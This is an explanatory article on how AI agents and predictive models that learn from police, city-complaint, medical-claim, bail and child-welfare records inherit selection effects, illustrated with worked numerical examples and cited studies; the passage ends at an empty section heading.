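# How AI agents that learn from institutional records inherit selection effects

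## What it means to learn about the world from records

Police forces, hospitals, insurers, welfare agencies and city governments keep files on the events they deal with, and computer systems now learn from those files to forecast crime, estimate medical risk or choose which buildings to inspect. The files omit events that nobody reported, detected or chose to write down. These omissions are systematic, so the same number of burglaries or illnesses leaves more entries in some places and groups than in others. A selection effect is the error of treating the recorded events as representative of all events. An AI system that learns from the files can inherit this error and act on it.

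An institutional record is an entry that an organisation makes in the course of its work, such as an arrest, an insurance claim or a complaint. Statisticians call such entries administrative data. David Hand's *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (2018) contrasts these data, which an organisation gathers to run itself, with data gathered to answer a question. Administrative data can be incomplete, though people often assume otherwise because a supermarket logs every sale and a tax office keeps every return. In Hand's example, a bank has the repayment history of every customer who received a loan but none for the applicants it turned away.

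The selection process is the chain of reporting, detection and decision that determines which events enter the records, and it differs between archives. *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) points out that in the United States, whether people seek care and whether they have insurance both affect whose illnesses appear in clinic data. Crime maps that draw on police files can miss unreported crimes, and Hand cites research by the British insurer Direct Line suggesting that many people don't report crimes for fear of lowering the price of their house. The recording probability is the chance that an event of a given kind, in a given place or group, ends up in the records.

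Missing entries are a different problem from false ones. Hand gives an example of false entries in *Hand writing administrative data* (2018). Shoppers at self-checkouts rang up avocados as carrots, which are cheaper, and one supermarket appeared to have sold more carrots than it had in stock. Real archives have both problems. The arithmetic below assumes that every entry is true, because missing entries do enough damage on their own.

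### Agents and world models

An agent is an AI system that forms beliefs from data and takes or recommends actions based on them, such as a program that reads a city's complaint log and proposes where to send inspectors. Its world model is what it has learned about how the world is and how it changes. This knowledge may be explicit, such as an estimate of crime in each district, or held in the numerical parameters of a neural network. Agents use world models to anticipate the consequences of an action before taking it, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition of "world model" and notes that researchers apply the term to both video generators and language models.

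*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most useful account of learning from records. It distinguishes the world, the data, and an "observation function" that turns the world into data. For a network that reads product reviews, the world contains the reviewers and their moods, the observation function is the writing and collecting of reviews, and the data are the text. For a police database, the world is the offences people commit, the observation function is the selection process, and the data are the entries. The network receives only the data, so whatever it learns about offences comes through a process it never observes directly.

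Health care already has such systems. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research database. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history and can generate synthetic health histories up to 20 years long. A history of diagnoses omits any disease that no doctor diagnosed, so a model can forecast diagnoses well and still understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor.

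### Two districts

People can use a model that has learned from an institution's files to predict what the institution will record next or to infer what is happening in the world. The answers to these two questions can be far apart, as a small invented case shows, even though the questions sound alike.

Districts A and B each have 1,000 residents, and every year 100 residents in each district are victims of one offence each. The police record 40 of the offences in A and 20 of those in B. Criminologists call the offences missing from official statistics, here 60 in A and 80 in B, the dark figure of crime. An agent that treats the police files as complete concludes that 4% of A's residents and 2% of B's were victims, and that A has twice as much crime as B, when the true share of victims is 10% in both districts.

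If the agent forecasts next year's files and nothing changes, it will predict 40 and 20 and be right, apart from chance variation. Its developer will check the forecast against the new entries and find it excellent. The agent will also be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. It gives a resident of A a 4% chance of appearing in the files as a victim, and 4% do appear. But the same numbers are badly wrong as estimates of who suffers an offence, and no test against the files will reveal the mistake, because the test data passed through the same selection process as the training data.

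A forecast of entries is enough for a police force deciding how many clerks it needs for next year's paperwork, and an insurer setting money aside for claims does not need to count accidents that nobody claims for. Problems arise when someone treats a forecast of entries as a forecast of the events themselves, for instance by sending A twice as many patrols because it supposedly has twice the crime. If the extra patrols lead to extra entries, the result may be a feedback loop, in which predictions guide action, the action produces records, and the records train the next predictions.

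*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used American health-care algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Its predictions of cost appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker. The scores reflected real spending, but hospitals used them as a guide to need.

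Institutions can also shape the outcomes in their files by how they handle a case. Courts see whether a defendant returns for trial only if they release that defendant. This is an example of selective labels, where outcomes are visible only for cases in which an official made a certain decision. A recorded outcome can also depend on what the institution did about the case, which is called decision dependency. For example, a family that receives help may have a better recorded outcome because of that help.

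### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing, using a scheme Donald Rubin published in 1976. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates the scheme with a school that asks its pupils about their weight to learn how many are obese.

Some pupils lose the questionnaire. Losing it has nothing to do with weight, age or anything else in the study, so the returned forms resemble a random sample of all the forms. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random". Having fewer answers makes the school's estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

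In the next case, some teenagers refuse to answer. The gaps now depend on age, which the school knows for every pupil. Say the school has 100 younger pupils, of whom 10 are obese, and 100 older ones, of whom 30 are. All the younger pupils reply and half the older ones do, regardless of weight. The returned forms show 25 obese pupils out of 150, about 17%, when the truth is 20%. The school can correct this because the replies are representative within each age group. It weights the two groups' rates, 10% and 30%, by the known group sizes and recovers 20%. The standard name for this case is "missing at random", which Mohan and Pearl report that several authors consider a misnomer, since the gaps are random only after accounting for the observed feature, here age.

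Some obese pupils also withhold their weight because they are embarrassed. Whether a weight is missing then depends on the weight itself, and such data are called "missing not at random". If 40 of the 200 pupils are obese and half of those stay silent, the school receives 180 forms with 20 obese pupils among them, or 11%. Sorting by age no longer helps, because obese pupils are still the ones missing within each age group. The school would receive the same forms if the 20 silent pupils were all slim, so it can't tell the two situations apart without the weights those pupils withheld.

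This third case is the hardest, though not always hopeless. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Van Buuren's statistics textbook, suggests finding more data about the causes of the gaps, or running what-if analyses to see how much the answer changes under different scenarios. Mohan and Pearl show that some quantities can be recovered even when others can't, depending on what causes what.

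In institutional records, whether a value is recorded often depends on the value itself. Of the 1,000 residents of district A, 40 are recorded in police files as victims of an offence. The other 960 have no entry, but 60 of them were also victims. A resident who suffered no offence can never generate an entry, so the presence of an entry depends partly on whether the resident was a victim. The police are in one respect worse placed than the school, which can at least count its blank forms. An unreported burglary leaves no blank form, so it is easy to assume that no burglary happened.

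### Identification

Whether a cleverer agent could do better depends on whether the quantity it wants to learn is identified, meaning that it could be worked out from unlimited data of the same kind under stated assumptions.

recorded offences = actual offences × recording probability

The files give the left-hand side of each district's equation, which is 40 for A and 20 for B. The right-hand side has two unknowns, so many pairs of values fit.

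| Offences in A | Share recorded in A | Offences in B | Share recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 100 | 20% |
| 40 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| 80 | 50% | 40 | 50% |
| 50 | 80% | 200 | 10% |

Every row produces files with 40 entries for A and 20 for B. In the first row the districts have the same amount of crime, in the next two A has twice as much as B, and in the last B has four times as much as A. A century of such files would still fit all four rows equally well. Mohan and Pearl, who prefer the term recoverability, write that when a quantity is not recoverable, "no algorithm, however smart, can yield a consistent estimate", meaning one that approaches the true value as data accumulate.

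An assumption or outside information can make up for not knowing what share of offences the police recorded. If that share were the same in both districts, it would cancel out of the comparison, and the files would identify the ratio of crime in A to crime in B as two to one, though not the number of offences in either. An agent that takes the files at face value in effect makes this assumption, probably without anyone having written it down, and it is false in the example. If instead a reliable survey of victims found that the police record 40% of offences in A and 20% in B, dividing the 40 recorded offences in A by 0.4 and the 20 in B by 0.2 would give 100 offences in each district. Without an assumption or outside information, we still know from the files that A had at least 40 offences. Limits like this are called bounds, the lowest and highest values of a quantity that are consistent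 with the data and the assumptions.

### Selection, random error and prejudice

Random error is the scatter that affects any finite set of data. Suppose chance determines whether the police record each offence. In a typical year, A's count will differ from 40 by about five, and B's from 20 by about four. Averaging the counts over 100 years reduces the scatter to about half an offence. But the averages still settle on 40 and 20, so the extra data make the agent more certain of a ratio of two to one, when the true ratio is one to one.

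Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this. The error of an average taken over recorded cases is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where *f* is the fraction of all cases that somebody recorded, *σ* is the spread of the values in the whole population, and *ρ* is the correlation between a case's value and its being on record. In the two districts, take the share of all offences that occur in A. The truth is 100 out of 200, or 0.5, and the files give 40 out of 60, or 0.67. The police recorded 60 of the 200 offences, so *f* is 0.3 and the middle term is about 1.53; *σ* is 0.5 and *ρ* works out at about 0.22. The product is 0.17, which is the gap between 0.67 and 0.5. Make both districts a thousand times larger, with the same recording probabilities, and none of the three factors changes.

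Even a tiny *ρ* can make a large dataset much less informative. For a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and supporting Donald Trump. This made some 2.3 million responses only as informative as a simple random sample of about 400.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) documents the same failure as it happened. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by about four points. The benchmark was itself administrative data, the count of doses that the Centers for Disease Control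 and Prevention compiled from state and local offices. That count had reporting delays, so the researchers also recalculated their results assuming it was wrong by 5% or 10%. It was still a sensible benchmark, because the health system itself gives and logs vaccinations. Administrative data can be very good where the recording probability is close to one.

The learner need not be prejudiced for this to happen. The agent that compared districts A and B only counted, and had no information about who lived in either. According to a July 2026 bulletin from the Presley Center, a criminology institute at the University of California, Riverside, crime prediction software can reproduce biases already in the data without itself being biased. Some of those biases come from unequal treatment by officials, and others from residents who distrust the police or think an incident too minor to report. The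 agent receives the same two numbers, 40 and 20, whatever the cause, and deleting race, income or any other personal detail from the files would not change them.

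## How arrests, complaints and claims come to be recorded

An agent that sees only the totals for districts A and B can't tell why their records differ. Researchers have learned more by following one kind of event at a time, from when it happens to when someone records it, and counting the cases that never get recorded. They have estimated these losses fairly directly for crimes and city complaints. For medical claims, the best evidence comes from comparing how much patients' care cost with how ill they were.

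### Crime reports

Most of the assaults and thefts in police files are there because somebody called the police. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics uses its National Crime Victimization Survey to estimate how often the police learn of a crime. Interviewers ask people aged 12 or over which crimes they suffered in the past six months and whether the police found out. The sample includes about 240,000 people in a typical year. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that the police learned of about 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes in 2024, though the shares vary widely by offence.

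| Offence | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

The jump in the robbery figure probably reflects the small sample rather than a change in victims' habits. In 2024 the Bureau was testing a new questionnaire on half its sample, so these estimates rest on the other half, about 109,000 people. At 2.2 robberies per 1,000 people, that half contains a few hundred robberies at most. The crime analyst Jeff Asher notes in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey* that the smaller sample makes the standard errors much larger. The changes for robbery and rape both pass the Bureau's test of statistical significance, but they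 go in opposite directions, while the figures for theft, a far more common crime, barely moved. The theft and simple assault figures are more reliable.

The Bureau switched fully to the new questionnaire in 2025. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, don't give the shares reported to police, and the final report is due in 2027. But they give the new questionnaire's results for 2024, when both versions were in use. The new version found 8.2 million violent crimes, compared with 6.7 million under the old one, and 62% more rapes and sexual assaults. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of*, observes that the gap was generally wider for crimes that victims often keep from the police. Car theft and robbery were exceptions, as the new version found 42% more car thefts and slightly fewer robberies. The survey's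 own probability of recording a crime therefore depends on how the interviewer asks about it. If the new questionnaire is more accurate, police files cover a smaller part of all crime than the old one implied.

Differences in reporting rates between offences are enough to distort a comparison of places. At the 2024 rates, if one neighbourhood had 100 car thefts and another had 100 thefts of other kinds, the police would learn of 75 in the first and 25 in the second.

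Reporting rates for the same offence also vary between places. In *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, the economist Steven Levitt (1998) analysed surveys of 26 large American cities from the early 1970s. The share of robberies that victims reported ranged from 44% in the lowest city to 65% in the highest. If those two cities had the same number of robberies, police in the second would hear about nearly 50% more of them. For household thefts, reporting rates ranged from 19% to 32%.

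Some of the reasons victims do or don't report a crime have little to do with its seriousness. Levitt notes that car theft is well reported because insurers require a police report. According to Tapp and Coen, victims may keep quiet because they fear reprisal, don't want to get the offender into trouble or doubt that the police would do anything. The Presley Center cites research in which reporting of violent crime fell as the share of noncitizens in a community rose. An agent comparing police files across such communities could conclude that one had less violence when its residents were actually more afraid of going to officials.

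### From the call to the arrest

After a call, an officer still has to write a report and choose a category for it. There is less evidence about this step. Levitt cites an observation that the share of crimes victims say they report had changed little since 1973, while the gap between those reports and the official count had steadily shrunk. If so, police departments were recording more of the crimes reported to them, and this explains part of the rise in recorded crime over those years.

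The share of reported offences that police record is hard to measure, as the figures for rape and sexual assault show. The Presley Center compares police figures, which fell from 0.45 to 0.40 per 1,000 people between 2022 and 2023, with survey figures, which rose from 0.40 to 0.78. It describes the survey figures as estimates of all victimisation, but they appear to cover only the offences that victims said they had reported. Tapp and Coen put the total for 2023 at 1.7 per 1,000 and the share reported at 46%, which gives 0.78. On that reading, police recorded about half of the reported cases in 2023 and slightly more than 100% of them in 2022, which is impossible for a recording probability. The two sources define the offence differently, and the survey estimate is too noisy to show what share police recorded.

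Crime figures also depend on how police classify incidents. Sergio Diaz, a retired police chief whom the Presley Center interviewed, recalled a Los Angeles police official who considered moving unreturned rental cars from "motor vehicle theft" to larceny. The public watches larceny figures less closely than car theft figures. Diaz didn't know whether the change went through, but it would have lowered the car theft figures even if no more cars were returned.

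Some police files never reach the national totals. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) counts 17,075 participating police agencies out of 19,558 enrolled. Those agencies serve 96% of the population that the enrolled agencies cover, so the gap in population is smaller than the gap in the number of agencies.

Many more cases drop out at the arrest stage. In 2025 American police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, according to Kiowa County Press' *Violent crime in US fell at record pace in 2025*. Police clear a crime by making an arrest or closing the case by "exceptional means", for instance because the suspect has died. In the survey, victims reported 51% of violent crimes in 2023 and 60% in 2024, excluding simple assault, which the FBI leaves out of its violent crime figures. Combining the survey's reporting rates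 with the clearance rates gives a rough estimate that police clear perhaps a quarter of serious violent crimes and about one property crime in 20. This assumes that officers write up every report, so the true figures are probably lower. An agent that learns about burglars from arrest files learns about the small minority whom the police caught, and they may differ from the rest in skill, luck or address.

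### Police numbers and recorded crime

Levitt's main question was whether a larger police force raises recorded crime even when actual crime stays the same. Victims may be more willing to report a crime when an officer is nearby, and a larger force has more time for paperwork.

Levitt first compared the 26 cities and found that victims generally reported more where there were more officers per resident. But after controlling for the victims' age, sex and race and for the amount of crime, the relationship was statistically significant only for robbery. Cities with many officers may also differ from others in ways those controls miss. Levitt then turned to the national survey for 1973 to 1991, which covered over 300,000 incidents but didn't identify the victim's city, so he used the average number of officers for cities of each size. The estimates were somewhat larger but weren't statistically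 significant.

The last method used police files alone, for 59 large cities between 1970 and 1992. Police learn of nearly every murder, so extra officers can't do much to the share of murders on file. If they raise the share of robberies on file, the ratio of recorded robberies to murders should rise as a city's force grows. Levitt assumed that each quantity changes by a fixed percentage for every 1% change in the number of officers. The ratio then changes by

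θ + β(robbery) − β(murder)

per cent, where θ is the effect on the share of robberies recorded and each β is the effect on the actual number of crimes. The method therefore isolates θ only if police deter robbery and murder equally well. If they deter robbery better, it understates θ.

Across all the methods, 28 of 30 estimates were positive, but only nine were statistically significant. The median estimate implies that having 10% more officers is associated with about 1.2% more reports for the same amount of crime. In a typical large city, that is about five more serious crimes recorded for each officer hired. The estimates from police files were the largest, which suggests to Levitt that how diligently officers record complaints may matter, as well as how willing victims are to make them.

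The effect is modest. In district A, 10% more officers would raise the yearly count from 40 to about 40.5, and chance alone moves that count by about five. But when a city hires officers and crime falls, a larger share of crimes is reported, so the recorded count falls by less than crime does. An agent learning from these records will therefore underestimate how much the police reduce crime.

Levitt studied crimes that mostly have a victim who can call for help. Drug possession has no such victim, so its arrest records largely reflect police activity, and the number of arrests depends heavily on where officers look. The Presley Center reports that drug arrests in the United States rose from about 581,000 in 1980 to more than 1.58 million in 2000, as police forces expanded the War on Drugs. Black and White Americans have consistently reported similar rates of drug use, but police have arrested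 Black Americans at much higher rates.

### City complaints

New Yorkers report fallen branches, broken pavements and similar problems through the city's 311 system, which receives over 3 million reports a year. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or residents who are slow to report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that the first report of each incident is not enough on its own to distinguish these explanations. They solve this by using duplicates, the second and later reports of the same incident, which cities often log anyway.

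The first report establishes that a tree is down. The later ones show how often people report a tree that is known to be down. Liu and colleagues assume that reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Their basic estimate of the rate is

λ = later reports ÷ total time observed after the first report

and the average delay between the tree falling and the first report is 1/λ. Imagine that a city watches 20 fallen trees in one neighbourhood for five days each after the first report, and receives 50 more reports. That is 0.5 per tree per day, so the average delay is two days. In another neighbourhood it watches 20 trees for just as long and receives 25 more reports. The rate is 0.25 and the delay four days. The number of fallen trees cancels out. With 200 trees and 250 later reports, the second neighbourhood would still have a delay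 of four days.

Counting has to begin after the first report, because a tree with no reports never enters the data. The end point also matters, because stopping just before each second report would give a count of zero duplicates everywhere. Liu and colleagues stop counting when an inspector or work crew deals with the tree or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. They show that this stopping rule is valid even though the city responds faster to trees with many reports.

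Slow reporting also leaves some incidents unrecorded. If a problem lasts *T* days before somebody clears it, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−λT) under the same assumptions. For a problem that lasts five days, the chance is 8% in the first neighbourhood and 29% in the second.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between June 2017 and June 2020. Residents reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees, as one would hope, but they also reported comparable problems at different speeds in different boroughs. The average reporting delay for a hazardous tree in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For trees in fair condition with root, sewer or pavement trouble, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. The differences between smaller areas were even larger, and the reporting rate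 in downtown Manhattan was three times that in Queens.

Reporting was faster in areas with higher population density, more graduates, higher incomes and a larger White share of the population, and slower in areas with a larger Black share. Each of these associations is small. A White share one standard deviation higher was associated with a 5.8% higher reporting rate, and the researchers don't claim that any of these characteristics causes the difference. Areas with faster reporting had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree. Some earlier studies had assumed that problems occur equally often everywhere and treated differences in complaint counts as differences in reporting. In these data, that method would have made the areas with faster reporting look slower.

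Tropical Storm Isaias, which struck New York on August 4, 2020, provided a good test of the method because people knew when the trees came down. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Liu and colleagues sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted reporting delay. The correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88 for the group averages but only 0.20 for individual incidents. A city can therefore use the method to identify which kinds of problem and which areas have slow reporting, but it is little help in estimating when a particular tree fell.

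Results were broadly similar in Chicago, based on 949,352 requests to the city's transport and water departments. People reported open fire hydrants fastest, and reporting speed again varied a lot by area. As in New York, denser areas reported faster and areas with a larger share of Black residents reported more slowly, but the relationship between reporting and some other social factors was different. An agent that learned New York's reporting habits couldn't safely assume that people in other cities report the same way.

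The method works for public problems that strangers come across separately. It doesn't suit bed bugs or food poisoning, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other before anyone complains. Even for trees, the main version of the model estimates that about two thirds of incidents could never have received a second report, perhaps because a resident was asking for a personal service or an official had marked the spot. Duplicate reports can't be used to measure how quickly people report these incidents, though a version of the model that doesn't allow for them gave similar results.

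After a complaint is filed, it still has to reach an inspector. *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes how New York's Department of Buildings sorts complaints by severity code and order of arrival before sending anyone out. Of 103,598 elevator complaints between 2020 and 2025, about 60% closed with no action and about 20% led to enforcement. An agent that treats "no action" as "no defect" will learn that elevators are safe wherever the department didn't follow up. Aldridge and colleagues say that complaints from historically underserved areas have fewer recorded defects for a similar reason.

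### Medical claims and costs

An illness produces a medical claim only if the patient gets care and somebody bills an insurer for it. The recorded cost therefore depends on both how ill the patient is and how much care they receive. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured what happens when a hospital treats cost as if it depended on illness alone.

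A study of an American algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for medical need covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the algorithm's risk scores to pick patients for a programme of extra care, and patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The researchers compared each patient's score with their number of chronic conditions and with test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

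At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, about 4.8 against 3.8. The gap arose because Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons for the lower cost include difficulty getting to a doctor, less trust in doctors, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if Black and White patients at the cut-off had been equally ill.

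The researchers then trained new models on the same patients' data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's developer confirmed the original problem in a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. The developer and the researchers then found that using a target that combined health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

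The algorithm was unusually easy to fix because the hospital already had a better measure of need than the one it was predicting. That measure still left out undiagnosed illness, so if Black patients also had more undiagnosed illness, the real gap was wider than the measured one.

### Histories that are complete only for some people

A model's inputs, like its target, can have gaps. American government agencies often hold medical claims for people on Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance programmes, but not for people with private insurance. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies how this affects models that score people for risk. A privately insured person who spent weeks in a psychiatric hospital appears in the public file with zero stays, just like somebody who was never ill, and nothing marks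 the zero as missing data.

In an invented example, a county has 200 publicly insured residents and 200 privately insured ones. In each group, half have had no hospital stays and half have had four. The true risk of some bad outcome in both groups is 10% for people with no stays and 30% for people with four. The county's file has the correct number of stays for the publicly insured residents but lists zero for all the privately insured ones.

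The file thus shows zero stays for 300 people, although 100 of them had four. The average risk across the 300 is 16.7%, and a model that learns from the file will give each of them that score. It will give 30% to the 100 publicly insured residents with four recorded stays.

| Resident | True risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public insurance, no stays | 10% | 16.7% |
| Public insurance, four stays | 30% | 30% |
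| Private insurance, no stays | 10% | 16.7% |
| Private insurance, four stays | 30% | 16.7% |

The two groups are equally at risk, but the average score is 23.3% for the publicly insured and 16.7% for the privately insured. If the county investigates the quarter of residents with the highest scores, all 100 will be publicly insured. The model also underestimates the link between stays and risk, putting it at 13.3 percentage points for four stays when the true figure is 20. Akpinar and colleagues prove that this underestimation occurs in general for a single feature that has the same distribution in both groups.

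If the model learned the true link, it would score every privately insured resident at 10%, and the difference between the groups would grow from 6.7 points to 10. Akpinar and colleagues found in their experiments that the true parameters can give less fair results than the biased ones, because the records still have gaps when the model scores a new person. Standard methods for missing data generally fail too, since they require knowing which values are missing. In theory, gaps of this kind can sometimes narrow a disparity between groups, but in realistic data they usually widened it. The researchers' own corrections had some success in reducing the damage.

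Virginia Eubanks made a similar criticism of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps officials in the Pittsburgh area decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Eubanks, whom Akpinar and colleagues quote, argued that the tool unfairly targets low-income families because it relies on data about people who use public services.

### Outcomes that exist only after a decision

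*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced the term "selective labels" and described the problem in health care, insurance and bail decisions. In bail decisions, a court sees outcomes only for the defendants it releases. Police face the same problem when they learn what is in a driver's car only by stopping and searching it.

The missing outcomes would matter less if the files contained everything the judge knew. Suppose a judge sees two groups of defendants whose files look identical. In one group, relatives come to court and promise to bring the defendant back, and in the other, nobody comes. The judge releases only the first group, and 5% of them fail to return. A model trained on these outcomes will assign a 5% risk to anyone with that kind of file, including defendants with no relatives in court, whose true risk might be 30%. Testing the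 model on other defendants whom the judge released won't expose the mistake.

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a test called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar cases. The lenient one releases 90 defendants. The strict one releases 70, and seven of them fail to return. To compare a model with the strict judge, the researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and have the model pick the 20 riskiest to detain. That leaves 70 people, all with known outcomes. If only five of them failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge at the same rate of release.

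The comparison depends on the judges receiving similar cases, which is plausible where courts assign cases roughly at random. It also assumes that the model would have detained the ten defendants whom the lenient judge kept in jail. Nobody knows how those ten would have behaved if released, so the test works best when the most lenient judge releases nearly everyone.

City records have the same gap. Liu and colleagues could identify duplicates in New York only for requests that an inspector had followed up, 63% of the total. They argue that this did little harm to their results, partly because the Chicago data don't have this gap.

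### Outcomes that the decision changed

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, used child-welfare data from Allegheny County to examine decision dependency, where a decision affects the outcome that is later recorded. A model trained only on outcomes can't distinguish a family that was never in much danger from one that the county's services helped, so it will treat both as low risk.

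This can even reverse a ranking. In the following invented example, the bad outcome is a new report of maltreatment.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 100 | 100 |
| Risk without services | 40% | 20% |
| Risk with services | 10% | 5% |
| Families who received services | 90 | 20 |
| New reports on file | 13 | 17 |

Families in Group 1 are twice as likely as those in Group 2 to come to harm without help, so caseworkers helped most of them. As a result, Group 1 looks safer in the files than Group 2. The model's forecast is correct as long as the county keeps helping the same families. But if officials use the scores to decide whom to help, they will move services away from Group 1, and up to 40 of its families will have new reports instead of 13. The problem gets worse as the caseworkers' help becomes more effective, because the families they help then look even safer.

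Coston and colleagues argue that a tool meant to guide such a decision should predict what would happen under a particular choice, such as leaving the family alone. Researchers can estimate this from families who received no services, after adjusting for how those families differ from the rest. The adjustment works only if the files contain the facts that influenced both the caseworkers' choices and the outcomes. If a caseworker acted on a worrying tone of voice that nobody wrote down, the estimate will be off by an unknown amount.

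The same problem affects how people check a model. A tool that correctly gives Group 1 a risk of 40% looks badly calibrated against files in which 13% had a new report. Coston and colleagues therefore propose versions of the usual accuracy and fairness measures that use the outcome without intervention. They estimate these with doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of the outcomes with a model of the caseworkers' decisions and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. They also found that adjusting a tool to satisfy a standard fairness measure can make it less fair by the corrected version.

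For each kind of entry, the table lists the people whose choices determine it and the mistake an agent is likely to make by taking such entries at face value.

| Record | Who decides on entry | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Crime report | Victim or witness, then a police officer | Too little crime, with petty theft and simple assault understated more than car theft |
| Arrest for a violent or property crime | Police, usually after a report | Too few offenders, especially for property crime |
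| Drug arrest | Police, by choosing where to look | Too little drug use overall, and least where police rarely look |
| City complaint | Resident who notices the problem | Too few problems, with start dates too late, where people report slowly |
| Inspection result | Staff who sort the complaints | Too few defects where inspectors seldom go |
| Medical claim or cost | Patient, doctor and insurer | Too little illness among people who get less care |
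| Medical history in public files | Agency that pays for the care | Too little need among the privately insured |
| Bail outcome | Judge who grants release | Usually too little risk for defendants like those in jail |
| Child-welfare outcome | Caseworker, and whoever reports the family again | Too little risk for families whom services helped |

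## How a predictive model learns the recording process

Developers fit a predictive model by adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the recorded cases as closely as possible. This procedure does not correct for cases missing from the records, so the model that best fits a selected set of cases reproduces the selection, whether it is a simple regression or a large neural network.

### What training converges to

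Let Y be 1 for a person who is ill and 0 for a person who is well, and let X be whatever else the file contains about that person, such as age. The model assigns a probability *q* that someone with features X is ill. Developers usually train such a model to minimise log loss, which is −log *q* for a person who is ill and −log(1 − *q*) for one who is well. If a share *p* of the recorded people with features X are ill, the average loss for them is

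loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and the only solution is q = p. With enough cases and a flexible enough model, the prediction therefore approaches P(Y | X, recorded), the share of ill people among those with features X who are on file. The developer usually wants P(Y | X), the share among everyone with those features. Bayes' rule connects the two:

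P(ill | X, recorded) = P(ill | X) × P(recorded | ill, X) ÷ P(recorded | X)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with the same features are ill, and a clinic has files on 60% of the ill and 10% of the well. Its files then cover 60 ill people and 90 well ones, so 40% of the people on file are ill, compared with 10% of the whole group. On these files, a model that correctly answered 10% would have an average log loss of 0.98, against 0.67 for a model that answered 40%. Training therefore moves the model away from the true share and towards 40%, which will also score better in a test on other files from the same clinic.

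It is easier to see which part of the selection matters by writing the same rule in odds:

odds on file = true odds × (recording probability if ill ÷ recording probability if well)

Here the true odds of illness are 1 to 9, and ill people are six times as likely as well people to be on file, so the odds on file are 6 to 9. If ill and well people with the same features were equally likely to be on file, training would recover the true risk, however small the clinic's share of the population. If ill people were six times as likely to be on file in every group, the model would overestimate every risk but still rank people correctly. The ranking can be wrong when this ratio varies between groups. Suppose 20% of a second group are ill, and its ill and well members are equally likely to be on file. The model will assign a risk of 20% to the second group and 40% to the first, although only 10% of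 the first group are ill.

Sick people leave far more data than healthy ones. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services, using the scale on which anaesthetists grade a patient's health. Patients in class 4, who have severe and life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Researchers who keep only patients with plenty of data will therefore keep too many sick ones.

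### Event rates and recording probabilities

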